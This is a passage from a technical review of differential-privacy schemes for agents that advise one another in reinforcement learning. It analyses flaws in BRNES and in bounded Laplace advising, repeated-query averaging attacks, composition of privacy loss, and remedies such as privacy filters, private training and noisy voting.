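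*The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) describes a similar fault in Laplace noise with its tails cut off. Some outputs are possible for one dataset but impossible for its neighbour, so releasing one of these outputs can reveal which dataset is the true one. Truncated noise meets only a looser definition of differential privacy, which allows the guarantee to fail with some probability δ. This is acceptable if δ is tiny. BRNES would need a δ of at least 0.68 for X and Y, and a δ of 1, which guarantees nothing, for rows with no values in common.

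The proof does support a narrower claim, that if two advisors have the same four values in a different order, one answer shifts the odds between them by a factor of at most e^ε. BRNES therefore hides which action each value belongs to, at least within a single row. This may explain why the attacker's success rate fell in the BRNES inference experiment, if that attacker chose the action with the highest number in each answer.

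A better attacker can often recover the order by comparing cells. In the previous section's three-cell corridor, the Q-values in cell B are 5.12 and 8. Suppose the attacker has seen both numbers but doesn't know which direction each belongs to. It has also seen that the highest Q-value is 6.4 in cell A and 10 in cell C. If ordinary steps earn nothing, moving from B to A is worth 0.8 × 6.4 = 5.12 and moving from B to C is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the attacker can match each number to its direction.

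This works best when the values have settled and few of the rewards are hidden. With four actions, one answer contains on average only 2.7 of the four values in the row. Those values are exact, and about two times out of three they include the highest one, which shows how far the cell is from the goal.

### Repairing BRNES, and the price

Both steps of the proof would hold if the advisor drew replacements from a fixed, public list of values instead of from its own row. It would first round each Q-value to the nearest value on the list, then keep or replace it as before, with d equal to the length of the list. Every advisor could then produce every possible answer.

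This costs accuracy. Suppose the list covers the range from −1.5 to 10, the lowest and highest single rewards in the BRNES experiments, at equal intervals. With four actions, the advisor then keeps each rounded value with these probabilities:

| Values on the list | Interval | Kept at ε = 1 | Kept at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.83 | 30% | 80% |
| 24 | 0.5 | 5% | 35% |
| 116 | 0.1 | 1% | 10% |

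With a short list, the advisor replaces fewer values with random ones, but the rounded values are too coarse to use. With four values on the list, three of X's Q-values (8, 5.9 and 5.12) all round to 6.17, so the advisee can't tell that moving right is best. With 24 values on the list, the rounded row is 8, 6, 5 and 4, which is precise enough, but at ε = 1 the advisor replaces 95% of them with random values.

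Sending only a recommended action would need less noise at the same ε. The list of actions is fixed and public, so randomised response satisfies its guarantee without rounding, and the advisor can use the whole privacy budget on one item. With four actions and ε = 1, it would name its true best action 48% of the time. The advisee would lose the benefits of Q-values, but it would get the right action far more often than from a BRNES answer at the same stated ε.

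### The bounded Laplace version

Randomised response suits numbers poorly because it makes all wrong values equally likely. If the true value is 8, the advisor is as likely to report −1.5 as 7.5. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, by Hossain and La, instead uses Laplace noise, which makes small errors more likely than large ones. The advisor adds this noise to each Q-value before sending it. If the result falls outside the range from the lowest reward, l, to the highest, u, the advisor redraws the noise until the result falls inside. In the paper's experiments, the range is again −1.5 to 10, a width of 11.5.

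Drawing again looks harmless, but Holohan, Braghin and colleagues (2018), in *The Bounded Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, proved that it usually breaks the guarantee. If the true value is at the edge of the range, half of the noisy values fall outside. Redrawing them roughly doubles the probability of everything inside. If the true value is in the middle, few noisy values fall outside and the probabilities hardly change. The difference gives the attacker extra information about the true value. To make up for it, the noise needs a larger scale than the usual Δ/ε:

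b ≥ Δ / (ε − ln ΔC)

Here ΔC is the probability that noise around a true value a distance Δ inside the edge of the range lands within the range, divided by the same probability for a true value at the edge. ΔC depends on b, so the designer has to find b by trial, for example by repeatedly halving an interval. *Differential Privacy Via a Truncated and Normalized Laplace Mechanism* (2019) also adjusts the scale for this effect. Holohan and colleagues found that an earlier method for training a classifier made the mistake of redrawing its noise without increasing the scale.

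Redrawing does no harm in the scheme that Hossain and La describe in their text, although it would in most others. They set the sensitivity to the full width of the range, Δ = u − l, so the two most distant neighbours are the two ends of the range. Noise around either end is equally likely to land inside, so ΔC is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the ordinary scale is large enough.

The algorithm weakens the privacy guarantee because it also multiplies the noise scale by the learning rate. At ε = 1, the scale should be 11.5 according to the text, but the algorithm uses 0.1 × 11.5 = 1.15. With so little noise, an output can be e^10 (about 22,000) times more likely when the Q-value is at one end of its range than at the other, so the guarantee for a single Q-value is ε = 10 instead of 1.

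An answer also contains four Q-values. BRNES divides the budget among them, but Hossain and La use the full ε for each one, so their ε for a whole row is actually 4 with the scale in the text and 40 with the scale in the algorithm.

The extra factor may come from Ye and colleagues, who also multiplied by the learning rate when they calculated their sensitivity. On this reading, the algorithm protects only the reward in a single update, and neighbouring Q-values differ by at most 1.15. The sensitivity then no longer equals the width of the range, so the exception does not apply. By the formula of Holohan and colleagues, a scale of 1.15 gives ε = 1.49 for each value, so the guarantee falls short on this reading too. Reducing ε to 1 would require a scale of about 1.85.

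Even with the smaller scale, this scheme has an advantage over BRNES. Any true value in the range can produce any noisy value in the range, so an attacker can't identify an advisor with certainty from one answer. To decide whether X's or Y's penalty is the true one, the attacker must tell 5.9 from 5.4, and the noisy value for "up" can make it at most 61% sure.

The small scale also keeps the advice useful. With a scale of 1.15, "right" (worth 8) stays ahead of "up" (worth 5.9) in roughly five out of six answers. A true guarantee of ε = 1 for the whole row would require a scale of 46. The most likely noisy value would then be only 1.28 times as likely as the least likely one, so the advisee would receive four nearly random numbers.

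The table compares the advising schemes. Its last column shows what a curious advisee can get from one exchange.

| Scheme | Who adds noise, and to what | Neighbouring inputs | Intended protection | What a curious advisee gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Differentially Private Malicious Agent Avoidance in Multiagent Advising Learning* | The advisee, to the rewards it uses to choose advisors | Systems with and without one agent | Against false advisors | Exact recommended actions |
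| Differential advising (Ye and colleagues) | The advisee, to Q-values it has received for a similar state | Two similar states | None; the aim is faster learning | Exact Q-values |
| Advising with different actions (Shen) | The advisor, to the Q-values behind its recommended action | Rows that differ in one action | None; the aim is more advice | A noisy action, and possibly exact Q-values from the comparison beforehand |
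| BRNES (Hossain and colleagues) | The advisor, to each Q-value it sends | Any two rows of the same length | Against curious advisees | Exact Q-values in scrambled order, with some missing |
| Bounded Laplace advising (Hossain and La) | The advisor, to each Q-value it sends | Any two values in the reward range | Against curious advisees | Noisy Q-values, at ε = 10 each instead of the stated 1 |

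## What happens to the protection when the same question is asked many times?

BRNES and its bounded Laplace version both draw fresh noise for every answer, and neither requires the advisor to check whether it has answered the same question before. A curious advisee can therefore ask about one cell repeatedly and combine the answers. Because only the noise changes between answers, each extra answer helps the attacker separate the noise from the true Q-values.

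### Averaging out Laplace noise

Against Laplace noise, the attacker takes the mean. A single draw with scale b has a standard deviation of √2·b. In the mean of m answers, positive and negative errors partly cancel, which leaves a standard error of

√2 · b / √m

Hossain and La's algorithm adds noise with a scale of 1.15, so one answer is typically off by about 1.6, but the mean of 100 answers is off by only about 0.16. With the scale of 11.5 described in their text, the same precision takes 10,000 answers, the most an advisor may give in their experiments.

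An error of 0.16 is small enough to expose private rewards. After one noisy answer, the attacker can be at most 61% sure whether the advisor is X or Y from the previous section, whose Q-values for moving up are 5.9 and 5.4. By averaging 100 answers, it can identify the right advisor about 94% of the time, and by averaging 215, about 99% of the time. The attacker can also estimate the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state, as it would with exact Q-values. After 100 answers, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.21, which is small enough to detect a penalty of half a point.

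This assumes that the advisor's Q-values do not change while the attacker is asking. An attacker that sends its questions quickly can usually finish before the advisor next visits that cell and updates its Q-values there.

### Correcting for redrawn noise

Redrawing out-of-range results pulls the average away from the true value. If the true value is 10, the top of the range, every answer is below it, and the average settles at 8.85 no matter how many times the attacker asks.

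The attacker can undo this shift if it knows the range and the scale. Liu (2016), in *Statistical Properties of Sanitized Results from Differentially Private Laplace Mechanism*, gives the distribution of redrawn Laplace noise and its mean as a function of the true value. For a true value q in a range from l to u, the long-run average of the answers is

q + (b / 2C) · [ (1 + B) e^(−B) − (1 + A) e^(−A) ]

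Here A = (u − q)/b and B = (q − l)/b are the distances from q to the two ends of the range, in units of the scale. C = 1 − ½e^(−A) − ½e^(−B) is the probability that a draw lands inside the range. The average rises with q, so the attacker can try different values of q until the formula matches the observed average. An average of 7.70 corresponds to a true value of 8, and 5.83 corresponds to 5.9. The correction hardly changes the precision for values like these.

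Averaging the answers works less well at the edge of the range. True values of 10 and 9.5 give averages of 8.85 and 8.71, which are so close that the attacker needs about 1,500 answers to tell them apart with 99% accuracy. This partly protects the entry for the last step into the goal, but the attacker can infer the goal's reward from cells further away.

Keeping the range and scale secret would probably not help for long. Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, studied the method behind TableBuilder, an online tool that the Australian Bureau of Statistics uses to publish census counts. The method adds random whole numbers between −r and r to the counts. An attacker who does not know r asks for the number of men in some group, the number of women, and the total. Men plus women minus the total would be zero without noise, so the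 result combines three noise values and can be at most 3r. After repeating this for many groups, the attacker divides the largest result by three and rounds up. When r was 5, the attack recovered it with a probability above 95% using 200 queries.

### Counting answers in randomised response

BRNES replaces Q-values instead of adding noise to them, so the attacker counts how often each value appears. At ε = 1, the true value appears with probability 0.30 and each of the other three with probability 0.23. If the attacker asks X about the same cell many times, the position for "right" will contain the true value, 8, slightly more often than 5.9, 5.12 or 4.12. The attacker takes the most frequent value as the true one.

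After 650 answers, 8 should have appeared about 195 times and each rival about 152 times. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 18, so the chance that a particular rival has appeared more often than the true value is about 1%. The attacker has to get twelve such comparisons right to place all four values in the row correctly. About 1,200 answers bring the risk of any mistake below 1%.

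The advisor's budget of 10,000 answers is enough to settle comparisons in 15 cells at 650 answers each, or to recover eight whole rows at 1,200 each. It would not cover all 100 cells of the medium grid, but it would cover a typical route there, which has only six or seven moves.

The number of answers needed grows roughly as 1/ε², so a smaller ε makes counting much slower. At ε = 0.1, one comparison takes about 69,000 answers to reach the same 1% error, far more than the advisor's budget of 10,000. An attacker that used the whole budget on one cell would still get about 81% of its comparisons right. The communication budget therefore offers some protection at this setting, but a single answer is so close to random that an honest advisee learns almost nothing from it.

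### How privacy losses add up

Composition rules combine the privacy losses of several answers. The simplest rule, basic composition, adds the losses. If the noise in each answer is independent, the probability of a series of answers is the product of the individual probabilities. Changing the secret can multiply each individual probability by at most e^ε, so it can multiply the probability of k answers by at most e^(kε), and the total loss is kε. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, state the rule for an attacker that, like a curious advisee, can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers.

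Basic composition cannot be improved without changing the definition of privacy. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, shows this with Laplace noise. Suppose the attacker is choosing between two possible secrets, one of which makes every exact answer higher. If every noisy answer lands above both exact values, each one favours the secret with the higher answers by the maximum factor, and the privacy losses add up in full. But this requires all the noise to be positive, which has a probability of 1 in 2^100 for 100 answers.

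Advanced composition takes advantage of how rare such cases are. It accepts a small failure probability δ and in return gives a smaller total for many weak answers. In the form that Kairouz and colleagues quote, k answers at ε each have a total loss of

ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1)

The first term grows with the square root of the number of answers, while the second grows in proportion to it. For 100 answers at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the terms are 4.8 and 1.05, so the total is about 5.9, compared with 10 under basic composition. Basic composition gives the lower total for fewer than 29 answers at the same ε and δ.

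At ε = 1, the second term alone is 172 and the formula gives 220, which is worse than the 100 from basic composition. Both rules give only upper limits, so the higher figure reflects a weakness of the formula, not a larger leak. Steinke proves a tighter version that replaces the second term with kε²/2. Kairouz and colleagues derived the exact worst case, which no rule can improve on. The table gives the totals for 100 answers, all at δ = 10⁻⁵ except basic composition, which needs no δ.

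| Rule | Total at ε = 0.1 per answer | Total at ε = 1 per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 10 | 100 |
| Advanced composition, formula above | 5.9 | 220 |
| Advanced composition, Steinke's version | 5.3 | 98 |
| Exact worst case, from the theorem of Kairouz and colleagues | 4.3 | 80 |

Even the smallest of these totals is a weak guarantee. An attacker that starts from even odds can be at most 52.5% sure after one answer at ε = 0.1, but up to almost 99% sure at a total of 4.3. At ε = 1 per answer, a total of 80 gives no useful guarantee. These figures are upper limits on what any attacker could learn. A particular attack may learn less, but the advisor can no longer guarantee that.

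### One answer or a lifetime

Hossain and colleagues use basic composition to combine the four Q-values in a row, but they do not use it across answers, even though their attacker sends repeated requests. Their experiments use ε = 1 per answer, so an advisor that gives all 10,000 answers has a lifetime ε of 10,000 under basic composition.

This problem is separate from the flaw in the BRNES noise described in the previous section. Suppose an advisor used a sound version of randomised response with four public values. To keep its lifetime privacy loss at 1 under basic composition, it could allow only 0.0001 per answer. It would then keep each Q-value with a probability of 25.0005%, compared with 25% by chance. Advanced composition with δ = 10⁻⁵ would allow about 0.002 per answer and raise the probability to 25.01%. An advisee could not detect either difference from any realistic number of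 answers.

A lifetime budget also has to cover all advisees together. If each advisee had its own budget, an attacker could join under several names, or several attackers could pool what they received.

### Why each state can't have its own budget

Giving each state a separate budget does not justify claiming a lower total, such as a total of 1 after the advisor has answered once about every cell at ε = 1. Separate budgets make sense when the answers depend on separate data, for instance when each one concerns a different group of people. The rows of a Q-table do not meet this condition, because a reward collected in one place affects the values in many others.

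In the three-cell corridor from earlier, raising the goal's reward from 10 to 11 raises the two Q-values in cell C, next to the goal, by a total of 1.64. The two in cell B rise by a total of 1.31 and the two in cell A by 1.15. Laplace noise with a scale of 1.64 would give an answer about C a guarantee of ε = 1 against a one-point change in this reward. With the same noise, ε would be 0.8 for an answer about B and 0.7 for an answer about A. If an attacker asks about each cell once, the guarantee for the three answers combined weakens to ε = 2.5.

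This is less than the 3 that basic composition gives, because discounting weakens the goal's influence on more distant cells. Steinke points out that a designer who knows how much all the answers can change together can base the noise on that sum instead of assuming the worst for every answer. In the corridor, the sum is 4.1, so noise with a scale of 4.1 would protect the goal's reward at ε = 1 for one question about each cell, but not for a second round of questions.

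The attacker can use the same connections to average over different questions. Suppose the goal is near the middle of the 10 by 10 grid, and the attacker knows that only the goal gives a reward. The best Q-value in each cell is then the goal's reward, discounted for distance, so each cell gives the attacker another noisy estimate of that reward, though estimates from distant cells are less precise. With ordinary Laplace noise, asking once about each of the other 99 cells reveals as much about the reward as asking 24 times about one cell next to the goal. An advisor that checked only for repeated questions would not detect this attack.

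Asghar and Kaafar demonstrated this kind of attack on the TableBuilder method, which defends against repeated queries by adding the same noise to any two queries that count exactly the same people. They divided a population into two groups in many different ways and queried the size of each group. The true counts always add up to the same total, but each division brings fresh noise, so averaging the noisy sums reveals the total. An attacker can find how many people share some characteristic by doing this with and without them and comparing the totals.

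The test of the attack used made-up data and the agency's actual algorithm, accessed through a programming interface, with noise of up to ±2. The target column had 107 possible values, and the attacker had to find the exact number of people with each. Dividing the population 50 ways gave 104 correct counts, and 200 ways gave all 107. The attack also recovered small counts that the tool hides by returning zero. A Q-table has a different structure from a census table, so these numbers do not apply to advisors, but the method needs only several questions whose exact answers have a known relationship. Q-values have such a relationship whenever the attacker knows the rewards for ordinary steps.

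### What a fixed total budget does to the advice

Asghar and Kaafar conclude that the soundest defence is to make the noise grow with the number of queries. For Laplace noise, the simplest way is to decide in advance how many answers to give, m, and spend ε/m on each. The scale for each answer is then m times larger. Averaging m answers reduces the error only by a factor of √m, so the mean of all of them has a standard error of

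√2 · m · b / √m = √2 · b · √m

where b is the scale that a single answer would need. This error grows with m, so the attacker gains nothing from the extra answers. It would learn more from one answer that used the whole budget.

The noise hurts honest advisees more, because each of them may see only one answer. The table starts from the scale of 1.15 and uses ordinary Laplace noise without redrawing. The third column shows how often "right" (worth 8) still has a higher value than "up" (worth 5.9) in a single answer.

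| Answers sharing the budget | Scale of the noise in each | "Right" ahead of "up" | Standard error of the mean of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 85% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 71% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 55% | 5.1 |
| 100 | 115 | 50.5% | 16 |

With ten answers, the comparison is already close to a coin toss, and ten is very few for an advisor that shares a 100-cell grid with nine other agents. The protection is also weak from the start, since a noise scale of 1.15 gives only ε = 10 for each Q-value.

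Advanced composition reduces the noise each answer needs when m is large. With a total of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Steinke's version lets the advisor give 100 answers, each with about 50 times the noise of a single answer instead of 100 times. For 10,000 answers, the figure is about 500 times instead of 10,000. This is still too much noise for the advice to be usable.

Once the budget runs out, the advisor has to stop answering or give up the guarantee. An attacker can therefore also cause harm by using up the budget with pointless questions, leaving honest advisees without help.

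### The same problem in federated learning

Defences without a differential-privacy guarantee face the same problem. *PRIVEE* (Madabushi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes one for vertical federated learning, in which several organisations hold different facts about the same people, such as bank records and purchases, and use them together to make predictions. Each prediction comes with confidence scores, and one participant can use the exact scores to reconstruct the others' private data. In PRIVEE, a trusted coordinator randomly alters the scores but keeps their order, so the predicted class never changes.

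A single altered set of scores is consistent with infinitely many originals, but repeated queries narrow them down. In an example from Madabushi and colleagues, the true score for one of two classes is 0.2. The coordinator multiplies it by a random number between 1 and 1.5, then subtracts 1. Three queries return −0.72, −0.78 and −0.74. The attacker adds 1 to each and gets 0.28, 0.22 and 0.26. It knows that the multiplier is never below 1, so the true score can't be higher than the smallest of these, 0.22.

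Taking the smallest answer works much faster than averaging. After T queries, its expected error is proportional to 1/T, while the error of the mean is proportional to 1/√T. For the score of 0.2, the expected error of the smallest answer is 0.025 after three queries and 0.001 after 99. The method works because the lower edge of the noise moves with the secret. In the bounded Laplace scheme, the edges are −1.5 and 10 whatever the true Q-value is, so the smallest answer reveals much less and the attacker has to rely on averaging.

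Madabushi and colleagues checked the formula by simulating up to 1,000 identical queries for one image from each of two standard datasets, at four noise levels. The attacker's error followed the predicted curve and approached zero at every level, though more slowly with stronger noise. The test covered only two images and the simpler of PRIVEE's two versions, but the mathematics does not depend on the choice of image.

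They recommend that PRIVEE users detect repeated inputs and set a query budget, and they derive a formula for the budget's size. In the example above, the coordinator can answer the same query at most six times if it wants to keep the attacker's chance of getting within 0.01 of the true score below one half.

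## How can an advisor answer many questions without the leak growing?

Repeated queries help an attacker because each answer carries fresh noise. There are four remedies, and each protects a different secret. An advisor can reuse its noise, refuse to answer after a certain point, or add the noise while it learns instead of when it answers. Several advisors can also combine their answers.

### Storing the noisy answer

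The simplest remedy is to draw the noise for each state once, save the noisy row, and send that row to everyone who asks about the state. An attacker who averages the identical answers then recovers only the saved noisy value, as *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2023) explains.

*RAPPOR* (2014), Google's method for collecting statistics from users, relies on this idea. Each user randomises the answer to a sensitive question once and keeps the result permanently. If that answer satisfies ε = ln 3 (about 1.1), an unlimited series of answers based on it does too.

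Storing noise and reusing it for repeated questions would stop the averaging attack on Hossain and La's bounded Laplace scheme, at least within one cell. An attacker trying to tell advisor X from advisor Y, whose penalties for hitting the edge differ by half a point, would stay at most 61% sure however often it asked about that cell. But the same penalty applies at nearly 40 places around a 10 by 10 grid, each with its own stored noise. An attacker that knows the other rewards can average across those places and identify the right advisor about 83% of the time.

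The guarantee therefore has to cover the whole stored table. Suppose the goal is near the middle of that grid. One extra point of reward at the goal raises the four Q-values in a neighbouring cell by a total of 2.92, and all 396 Q-values in the grid by a total of about 143. Laplace noise with a scale of 2.92 gives ε = 1 for that cell's row but ε = 49 for the whole table, and further questions don't raise this ε above 49. To reduce the table's ε to 1, the advisor would need noise with a scale of 143 on values that are never above 10.

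Attackers can also look for differently worded questions that mean the same thing. Diffix, a commercial database tool, generates its "sticky" noise from the wording of a query and the set of people it matches, so an identical query always gets identical noise. In *When the Signal is in the Noise*, Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) added dummy conditions that changed the noise but hardly changed the question. On four real datasets, they inferred a private attribute for at least 93% of users, with 93% to 97% accuracy and a median of 304 queries per user. A version that used at most 32 queries per user worked on 55% of users.

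The attack on Diffix shows that an advisor must recognise equivalent questions. If a robot's state includes its battery level, for example, an attacker could ask about the same cell at 50%, 51% and 52% charge and average the answers. The attack does not show that properly scaled stored noise fails, because Diffix has no differential-privacy guarantee.

Stored answers become outdated as the advisor learns. When a Q-value changes, the advisor can either keep sending the old answer or draw new noise, which gives the attacker another sample and reveals that the value changed. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (2017) points out that stored answers therefore violate differential privacy, since an observer can tell a changing value from a constant one no matter how small ε is. A new answer about a cell also reveals that the advisor has just passed through it. Fresh noise in every answer would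 make this harder to detect.

The advisor could hide its movements by redrawing the whole table on a fixed schedule. Each new table would add to the privacy loss, so ten tables at ε = 1 each would bring the total to as much as ε = 10.

### Keeping an account of the loss

An advisor that keeps learning needs a limit on the total leak from all its answers. Shen's thesis, discussed earlier, gives a suitable standard called the "private prediction interface", which requires the entire sequence of queries and responses to satisfy ε-differential privacy. A cap on the number of answers, such as the one in Shen's advising scheme, meets this standard only if each answer has a known privacy loss and the losses add up to no more than ε.

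A privacy filter does this accounting with a preset cap. Before each answer, it adds that answer's privacy loss, ε, to the running total and blocks the answer if the new total would exceed the cap. With a cap of 1, an advisor could give ten answers at ε = 0.1, or five at 0.1 and one at 0.5. The guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses each question, and the advisor chooses each ε, after seeing the earlier answers. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced the filter along with the odometer, which tracks the loss without a preset cap but gives slightly weaker bounds.

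More precise accounting can make the filter fail. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter that calculates the exact combined loss of all the answers so far can let the real loss exceed the cap when the losses from later answers depend on earlier answers. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) also constructs cases where such a filter fails. The excess is limited, because ε and δ each grow by a factor that depends only on powers of logarithms.

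Filters for Gaussian noise avoid this problem and allow more answers. They measure privacy loss by a number μ, where telling two secrets apart is at least as hard as telling a normal distribution centred at 0 from one centred at μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The squares of the μ values add up, so a cap of μ = 1 allows 100 answers at μ = 0.1. An attacker choosing between two equally likely secrets could be right at most 52% of the time after one of these answers and 69% after all 100. Hiding a one-point change in the goal's reward at μ = 0.1 still takes heavy noise, with a standard deviation of about 15 in each Q-value of a neighbouring cell.

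Better accounting also does not reduce how often the advisor must consult its private data, as *A Bernstein-Type Variance-Adaptive PMW Mechanism for DP Query Release* (2026) notes, but reusing earlier answers does. *ReBound* (Lahjouji and He, 2026) presents a database system that answers new queries from saved results, with less additional privacy loss or none. An advisor could likewise use its privacy budget only when it first answers about a state. With a total budget of 1 and 0.1 used per row, it could describe ten states in all and repeat those ten rows without limit.

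An advisor has to count its answers to all advisees against one shared privacy budget. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined a draft web standard for measuring advertising, in which each browser kept a separate privacy budget for every advertiser. If advertisers pool their results, the privacy losses add up. The paper proved that separate budgets can fail even without collusion, when one party's results influence the data that another party later queries. The leak to a single party can then grow in proportion to the number of parties. Agents that learn together face the same problem, because advice changes how the advisee acts, which can change what the advisor experiences next and therefore what it tells other agents.

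With a shared cap, an attacker who joins under many names can more easily use up the budget and stop the advisor from answering. Tholoniat and colleagues addressed the equivalent attack by fake websites by linking the budget to real user actions. They gave each site a quota and limited how many quotas one action can draw on. The damage then depends on how many genuine actions the attacker can obtain rather than how many names it invents. The draft standard has adopted this method.

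An advisor could adapt this by answering only agents it can confirm are near the queried cell and by limiting how much of the budget each visit can use. An attacker would then need physical robots as well as identities. The budget would last longer, but honest advisees would still use it up eventually.

The filter also doesn't account for leaks outside the answers it counts. Its own refusals are harmless if they depend only on the published privacy losses, unlike refusals in the existing schemes, which depend on visit counts.

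### Learning privately, then answering freely

Once a procedure satisfies differential privacy, anyone can process its output in any way without weakening the guarantee, as long as they don't use the private data again. This property is called post-processing. An advisor can therefore add noise while it learns, freeze the result, and then answer any number of questions from it without further privacy loss.

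Suppose the only secret is the goal's reward of 10 points, and everyone knows the map and the other rewards. The advisor adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1 to the reward once, gets 9.3, and computes its entire Q-table from that number. This hides a one-point change in the reward at ε = 1, whereas adding separate noise to each Q-value needed a scale of 143. An attacker that asks about every cell a thousand times can work out the 9.3 but not the 10. The best moves are the same for both rewards, so the advice remains good, but the table still reveals the route.

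In practice, an agent usually has to learn its Q-values from many rewards. In *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces*, Wang and Hegde (2019) developed a method for doing this privately when a state can be any point on a line. Adding separate noise for each of infinitely many states would require an unlimited amount of noise, so they add one random function to each action's Q-values. The function has similar values at neighbouring points, so slightly altering a question does not give the attacker a fresh sample of the noise.

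The agent draws the function piece by piece. When it reaches a new state, it draws and stores a noise value consistent with those it has already drawn for nearby states. It then uses the noisy Q-values to choose its action and calculate its next learning update. It can occasionally discard the function and start a new one.

Two reward functions count as neighbours even if they differ at every state and action, as long as no difference exceeds 1. The noise required grows with the square root of the number of updates. An advisor using this method should answer with the noisy function, which the proof covers, even though the last line of the printed algorithm returns the trained function without the noise.

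Wang and Hegde tested the method on one small simulated task, averaging over ten runs. With more noise, the agent needed more experience to earn the same reward. At ε = 0.45, their agent still improved with training, while agents trained with two other methods that met the same guarantee did not.

Most later work instead protects the complete record of one user's episode. In *Differentially Private Policy Gradient*, Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025) train a neural network that chooses actions directly. The algorithm calculates a correction to the network from each user's episode, shrinks any correction above a fixed size, averages the corrections of a group of users, and adds Gaussian noise. It uses each episode in only one update, so further updates do not add to that user's privacy loss.

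The table shows the average reward in six simulated tasks, where higher is better. The standard method without privacy is called PPO.

| Task | PPO, no privacy | Less noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 493 | 496 | 376 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −82 | −83 | −90 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 2,106 | 1,549 | 1,328 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 2,208 | 645 | 809 |
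| Insulin dosing, version 0 | 79 | 110 | 17 |
| Insulin dosing, version 1 | 100 | 21 | −25 |

Privacy protection reduced performance little in the two simplest tasks until ε came close to 1. Rio and colleagues also report a limited effect on insulin dosing, but their figures do not support this well. They tested dosing at two noise levels, which correspond to ε of about 38 and 8. An ε of 38 is too weak to guarantee anything useful, and at 8 the average reward fell sharply in both versions. The results also varied a lot between runs, by around 50 points in most of the dosing tests.

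Theoretical work has concentrated on joint differential privacy, which requires that changing one user's episode have almost no effect on the final policy or anything the other users receive. The requirement excludes the actions recommended to that user, since good recommendations must depend on the user's own situation. The guarantee holds even if all the other users collude, so it suits an advisor that learns from many people, some of whom may try to infer others' data. *Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Qiao and Wang, 2024) extended it to two agents with opposing interests.

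Three results from 2026 widen its reach:

- He and Zhou (2026), in *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, gave the first guarantee for online learning that is not limited to tables or linear formulas. The agent updates its policy only once per batch of episodes, so each episode takes part in fewer updates. The reward lost to privacy grows roughly as K^(3/5) over K episodes, so ten times as many episodes bring about four times the loss.
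- He (2026), in *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards*, protects each user's reward function as well as the episode. The bound on lost reward grows as K^(3/4) with or without privacy, and the extra terms for privacy grow more slowly. The method assumes that rewards and movements follow linear formulas, and that the learner sees the full reward function after every episode.
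- Lu, Gajane and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration itself is Joint Differentially Private*, studied an algorithm that already adds noise to its value estimates in order to explore. They proved that this noise provides some privacy without any addition.

For S states, A actions and K episodes of H moves each, Lu and colleagues give the loss as

ε = X + 2√(X · ln(1/δ)), where X = 2AK / (H² · ln(2HSA))

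On a 100-cell grid with four actions, 20 moves per episode and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 4.8 after 200 episodes but more than 50 after 10,000. The free protection therefore wears off during long training. It also covers only the rewards in one episode, because the proof assumes neighbouring episodes contain the same states and actions.

Protecting individual episodes does little for an advisor that repeats itself, as with the taxi trips described earlier. A delivery van that takes the same route on 100 days would need a privacy guarantee 100 times stronger for each trip to hide that route.

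Private learning is also hard to use when agents advise one another while still training. The advisor can answer any number of questions without increasing the leak only if it uses a version already made private. If it later learns from new experience, the new version needs its own guarantee, and old experience loses some protection each time the advisor reuses it.

### Letting several advisors vote

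A group of advisors can hide each member's answer by releasing only the result of a vote. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced this method, called PATE, for image classifiers and other models in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. PATE trains each voter on a separate part of the private data, counts the votes for each option, adds Laplace noise to every count, and announces the option with the highest noisy count. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes noisy voting as the dominant way to make private predictions.

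Suppose 25 advisors vote on the best move from a cell. Right gets 18 votes, up gets 4, left gets 2 and down gets 1. A trusted collector adds Laplace noise with a scale of 4 to each count. If one advisor changes its vote, one count falls by one and another rises by one, so the privacy loss for the answer is ε = 2/4 = 0.5.

For "up" to overtake "right", the noise has to make up a difference of 14 votes. The probability that the difference between two Laplace draws of scale b exceeds t is

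½ · e^(−t/b) · (1 + t/2b)

With t = 14 and b = 4, this is about 4%. With the other two moves included, the collector announces the true winner about 93% of the time. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) recommends judging noisy votes by this probability. A single advisor using randomised response at ε = 0.5 would name its best action only 35% of the time, so a large group that mostly agrees gives much better advice for the same privacy loss.

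The budget limits how much can leak about any one advisor, including its Q-values and experience, as long as changing that advisor alters only its own vote. This is safe to assume in PATE, where the voters learn separately, but it may not hold if advisors have learned from one another's advice. If a change in one advisor's experience altered five votes, the privacy loss could be 2.5 instead of 0.5. The budget does not protect what the advisors have in common. If all 25 know a private shortcut, the vote will reveal it.

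The collector must receive the votes privately. In the protocol of da Silva and colleagues, the advisee counts the votes itself, so a curious advisee would see each advisor's exact recommendation. A cryptographic protocol among the advisors could replace the trusted collector.

The privacy losses still add up. At ε = 0.5 per vote, simple addition gives a total of up to 50 for 100 answers. Papernot and colleagues used a noise scale of 20 for one of their image tasks, and the standard formula gave a total of 5.8 for 100 votes. Accounting for how strongly the voters agreed reduced this to 2.04. That much noise requires a large group. With 25 advisors, it would put "up" ahead of "right" 34% of the time, compared with 0.2% for 250 advisors split in the same proportions.

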